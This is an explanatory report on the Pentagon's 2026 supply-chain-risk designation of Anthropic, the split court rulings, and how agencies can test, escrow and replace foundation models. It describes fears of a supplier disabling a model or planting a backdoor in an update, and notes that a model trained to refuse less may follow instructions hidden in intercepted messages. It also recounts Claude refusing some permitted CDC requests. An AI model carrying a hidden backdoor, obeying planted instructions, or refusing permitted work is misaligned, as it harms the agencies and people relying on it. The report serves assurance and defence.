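The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

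Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while her case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The final rulings also went in opposite directions. The right-hand column draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

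| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns covert sabotage | No, openly controlling what a product does can be enough |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
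| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

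### Could Anthropic change or disable Claude?

In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its public criticism, and a remark by one of its executives questioning how a contractor had used Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record connect the remark to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

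Michael did not explain how Anthropic could technically interfere. In sworn statements, the company's staff said that once they hand a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, they cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The version for national security users includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Only the contract enforced the two limits.

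The government offered no evidence against this. Michael still said in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the original fear unfounded. The court noted that the Pentagon decides when to install future versions and tests each one first, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority gave updates more weight, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber".

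The undisputed evidence strongly supports Lin's view of models already in use. The Pentagon's concern about future versions has more technical merit than its lawyers showed, because tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor. But they can miss one in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude does not remove the risk of a poisoned update, although the Pentagon may trust another company's motives more.

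### Tests that could settle the question

Whether a supplier can interfere depends mostly on where the model runs. If the triage tool's foundation model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can close the agency's account or change the model within minutes. The developer has no direct access to the model if the agency holds the weights on its own classified machines, with no outside connection and no supplier accounts.

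The agency can test whether the tool works without the supplier by running a cut-off drill. Engineers install a copy of the tool on isolated machines, remove every supplier password and run it for 30 days. They also move the system clock forward a year to check for licences that would expire in that time. Each day they check the file hashes and rerun the same 1,000 messages, whose scores should not change. If the tool stops when a licence expires, the supplier had a way to disable it, whether or not anyone intended that.

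The drill can't rule out hidden behaviour that a particular message would trigger, so the agency still needs to look for backdoors. The drill also tests only the current version. When a new version arrives, the agency could send the same 2,000 permitted requests to both versions and compare their refusals. If the old version refuses 12 and the new one refuses 90, the developer has probably added a restriction, and the agency can keep the old version while it investigates.

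A restriction can cause trouble without bad intent. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. Testing the model on the agency's real requests before deployment would probably have revealed the refusals.

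### Who should decide what a model may do?

The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces can't make plans that depend on a company's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander may not have time for that call, and voters can't remove a company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

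Anthropic's best argument for its use limits is that it knows its model's weaknesses. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Removing the limits from a contract does not make the model more reliable, so an agency should treat them as evidence about the model's operational design domain and run its own tests before using the model outside those limits.

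Besides its technical reasons, Anthropic objected that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that dropping the limits would contradict its values. No accuracy test can settle those objections. A government can reasonably reply that legislators and courts decide what surveillance is lawful, but a company can still reasonably decline to take part. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors.

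If the two sides can't agree, the customer's obvious option is to buy from someone else, but critics object that the Pentagon went much further. An early analysis in the legal publication Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about supplier reliability but argued that its designation of Anthropic exceeded what the law allows. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from that ruling, similarly argued that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

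The D.C. Circuit majority answered that motive is irrelevant to the risk, and held that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor. That is a reasonable concern for a department with thousands of suppliers. But punishing a company that openly states its limits could weaken assurance, because other suppliers may keep quiet about uses for which their own models are unsafe.

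### What removing refusals would require

The Pentagon has reportedly asked OpenAI for a model that refuses fewer requests. Analysts may well need one, because safeguards meant for the public can hinder their work. A supplier might respond by changing a contract term, switching off a filter outside the model or retraining the model itself. Retraining produces new weights, so the agency has to repeat its full set of tests.

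The agency also needs new tests for the questions that the model used to refuse, because nobody has measured how well it answers them. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, refuses 400 and gets 192 of the other 9,600 wrong, an error rate of 2%. After retraining, it also answers the 400 but gets 60 of them wrong, or 15%. Its overall error rate rises only to about 2.5%, a change that could easily go unnoticed even though the new mistakes may concern explosives or targets.

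Some refusals act as safeguards. If a model used to refuse to compile files on people unless the user stated a legal basis, the agency now needs software or a supervisor to check for one. It may want to let only certain specialists ask about chemical weapons, and to log each request. Testers should also repeat the hostile-message tests, because a model trained to refuse its users less often may be more likely to follow instructions hidden in an intercepted message.

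Finally, the agency should keep refusals that reflect a limit on what the model can do, such as declining to identify a person from an image that is too blurred. Training that rewards any answer could replace these refusals with confident guesses. Testers can check for this by including 200 questions that nobody could answer from the material provided and counting how many the model attempts.

### The cost of replacing Claude

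By September 2026, when the 180 days ran out, the Pentagon had reportedly moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. An official acknowledged that relying on one model had been a mistake. The 90% figure doesn't measure how thoroughly officials tested the replacements.

Contractors also had to adapt. Trade associations told the California court that companies had lost contracts and faced re-engineering their products for the government. They said some companies did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped produce. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency that had no part in the dispute.

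Each replacement needs its own assurance, because a different foundation model makes different mistakes. Suppose the old supplier gives 30 days' notice, but it takes 90 days to tune and fully retest the triage tool and obtain a new decision. Analysts would then have only keyword searches for 60 days, and each day they would miss 40 important messages that the tool should have found, or about 2,400 in all.

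An agency under that pressure will be tempted to shorten the tests. If it shortens them, the official should approve only limited emergency use until testers finish the full tests.

### Nine preparations and their gaps

An agency can do most of the work before any dispute begins. No single measure is enough.

| Preparation | What it provides | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Written use terms | An agreed list of permitted and banned uses | Uses that nobody foresaw, and a refusal to renew |
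| Control of updates | No change to the model without the agency's approval | A model that falls behind, with flaws only the supplier can fix |
| Locally held weights | A model that runs without the supplier's servers | Loss of the legal right to use it, and faults the agency's staff can't repair |
| Escrow | A copy of the weights and code if the supplier fails | Staff and computers to run them, and disputes outside the release terms |
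| Notice period | Time to prepare a replacement | Bankruptcy, or a government order that takes effect at once |
| Step-in rights | Power to take over the service temporarily | Engineers who leave, and companies that never agreed to the terms |
| Portability | Data, instructions and tests that work with another model | Differences in how the new model behaves |
| Second supplier | A tested alternative | A failure that affects both suppliers |
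| Rehearsed switch | Evidence that the change works in practice | Conditions that the rehearsal left out |

The contract's terms of use should name who decides doubtful cases and how quickly, so that nobody has to call the supplier for a decision during an operation. One possible compromise lets the supplier object in writing and end the contract 180 days later. During that time the agency would stop any use that the contract clearly bans and continue the rest. The supplier could still leave, but it couldn't cut off permitted uses without warning. This won't satisfy a supplier that considers a permitted use gravely wrong, so the two sides should discuss difficult examples before they sign.

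**Weights and escrow.** Many escrow agreements release the deposited material when a supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting a product. A solvent supplier that objects to how the agency uses its model may meet neither condition, so the agency should ask for terms that release the weights if the supplier withdraws the model for any reason. If the supplier built on another company's foundation model, the developer of that model has to agree as well, because the supplier can't put another company's weights in escrow without permission.

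The agency must also be able to run what it receives. Many specialised AI chips don't have enough memory to hold a model with 70 billion weights. If each of the day's 100,000 messages takes two seconds, the agency would need at least three copies of the model running at once, because the work adds up to 200,000 seconds and a day has 86,400. It would need more copies for busy hours. It would also need engineers who know the ranking software, the settings and the filters. The agency can't know whether the escrowed files are complete until it has started the model from them.

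**Step-in rights** let the agency take over a failing supplier's work, for example by running its servers and paying its subcontractors directly. They work better for the prime contractor's ranking software than for the foundation model, which only a few people at its developer may be able to repair. A government might compel a company to continue, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic. But an agency also depends on its supplier to report faults candidly, and a company forced to continue may report only what the law requires.

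The agency should own its labelled messages, test programs and written instructions, and store them in formats that don't depend on one supplier. It should also have the right to tune another model on the subcontractor's 240,000 traceable messages, because changes to one model's weights generally don't work in a different model. The new model may also respond differently to the same instructions, so being able to reuse the tests is more important than being able to reuse the instructions.

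Suppose it costs £150,000 a year to keep a second supplier's model tuned and tested, and there is a 10% chance each year of losing the first. A ready replacement would avoid most of the 60-day gap, so it would save an average of about 240 important messages a year, at about £625 each. That is probably worth paying, and the second model would also help during ordinary outages. But if both suppliers build on the same foundation model, or rent computers from the same cloud company, a decision by that one company could stop both. The supply-chain map should show any such shared dependence before the agency pays for a backup.

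Once a quarter, the agency could move five analysts to the second model for a day and time the switch. This can reveal problems that wouldn't appear in a contract. For example, a switch planned to take one hour might take nine because only an absent engineer knows a password. Analysts should also practise with keyword searches alone, in case both models fail. On practice days, the tool can keep running in the background so that staff can check its results the next morning for any messages the analysts missed.

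### Would a domestic model be safer?

The dispute strengthens one argument for national control of AI. As written, Hegseth's order of 27 February barred any company that did business with the American military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. If the triage tool had used Claude, and its British prime contractor also sold to the Pentagon, the contractor might have had to choose between Claude and its Pentagon business. A British agency could then have lost its tool even though neither Britain nor Anthropic wanted that. The American government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order, but Lin blocked it only after nearly four weeks.

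A domestic supplier would have protected the agency from that order, but not necessarily from the supplier's own objections, since Anthropic is an American company and its dispute was with the US government. A state-owned model would give the agency more control over use terms and updates, but it would cost a great deal and might perform worse. It would also leave the agency with one supplier unless the state paid for a second.

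Holding an allied country's open-weight model on British machines is a cheaper way to gain some of the same control. Nobody abroad can switch it off, though the agency would have to maintain it and might wait a long time for a better version. According to a guest article for techUK, Britain's sovereignty gap is in assurance, and for the triage tool, assurance is a sensible place to spend money first. An agency with its own test messages, skilled testers and a rehearsed replacement can leave a foreign supplier within days. If it can't test models, it has to keep the one it has, even if that model is domestic, or switch to another it can't judge.
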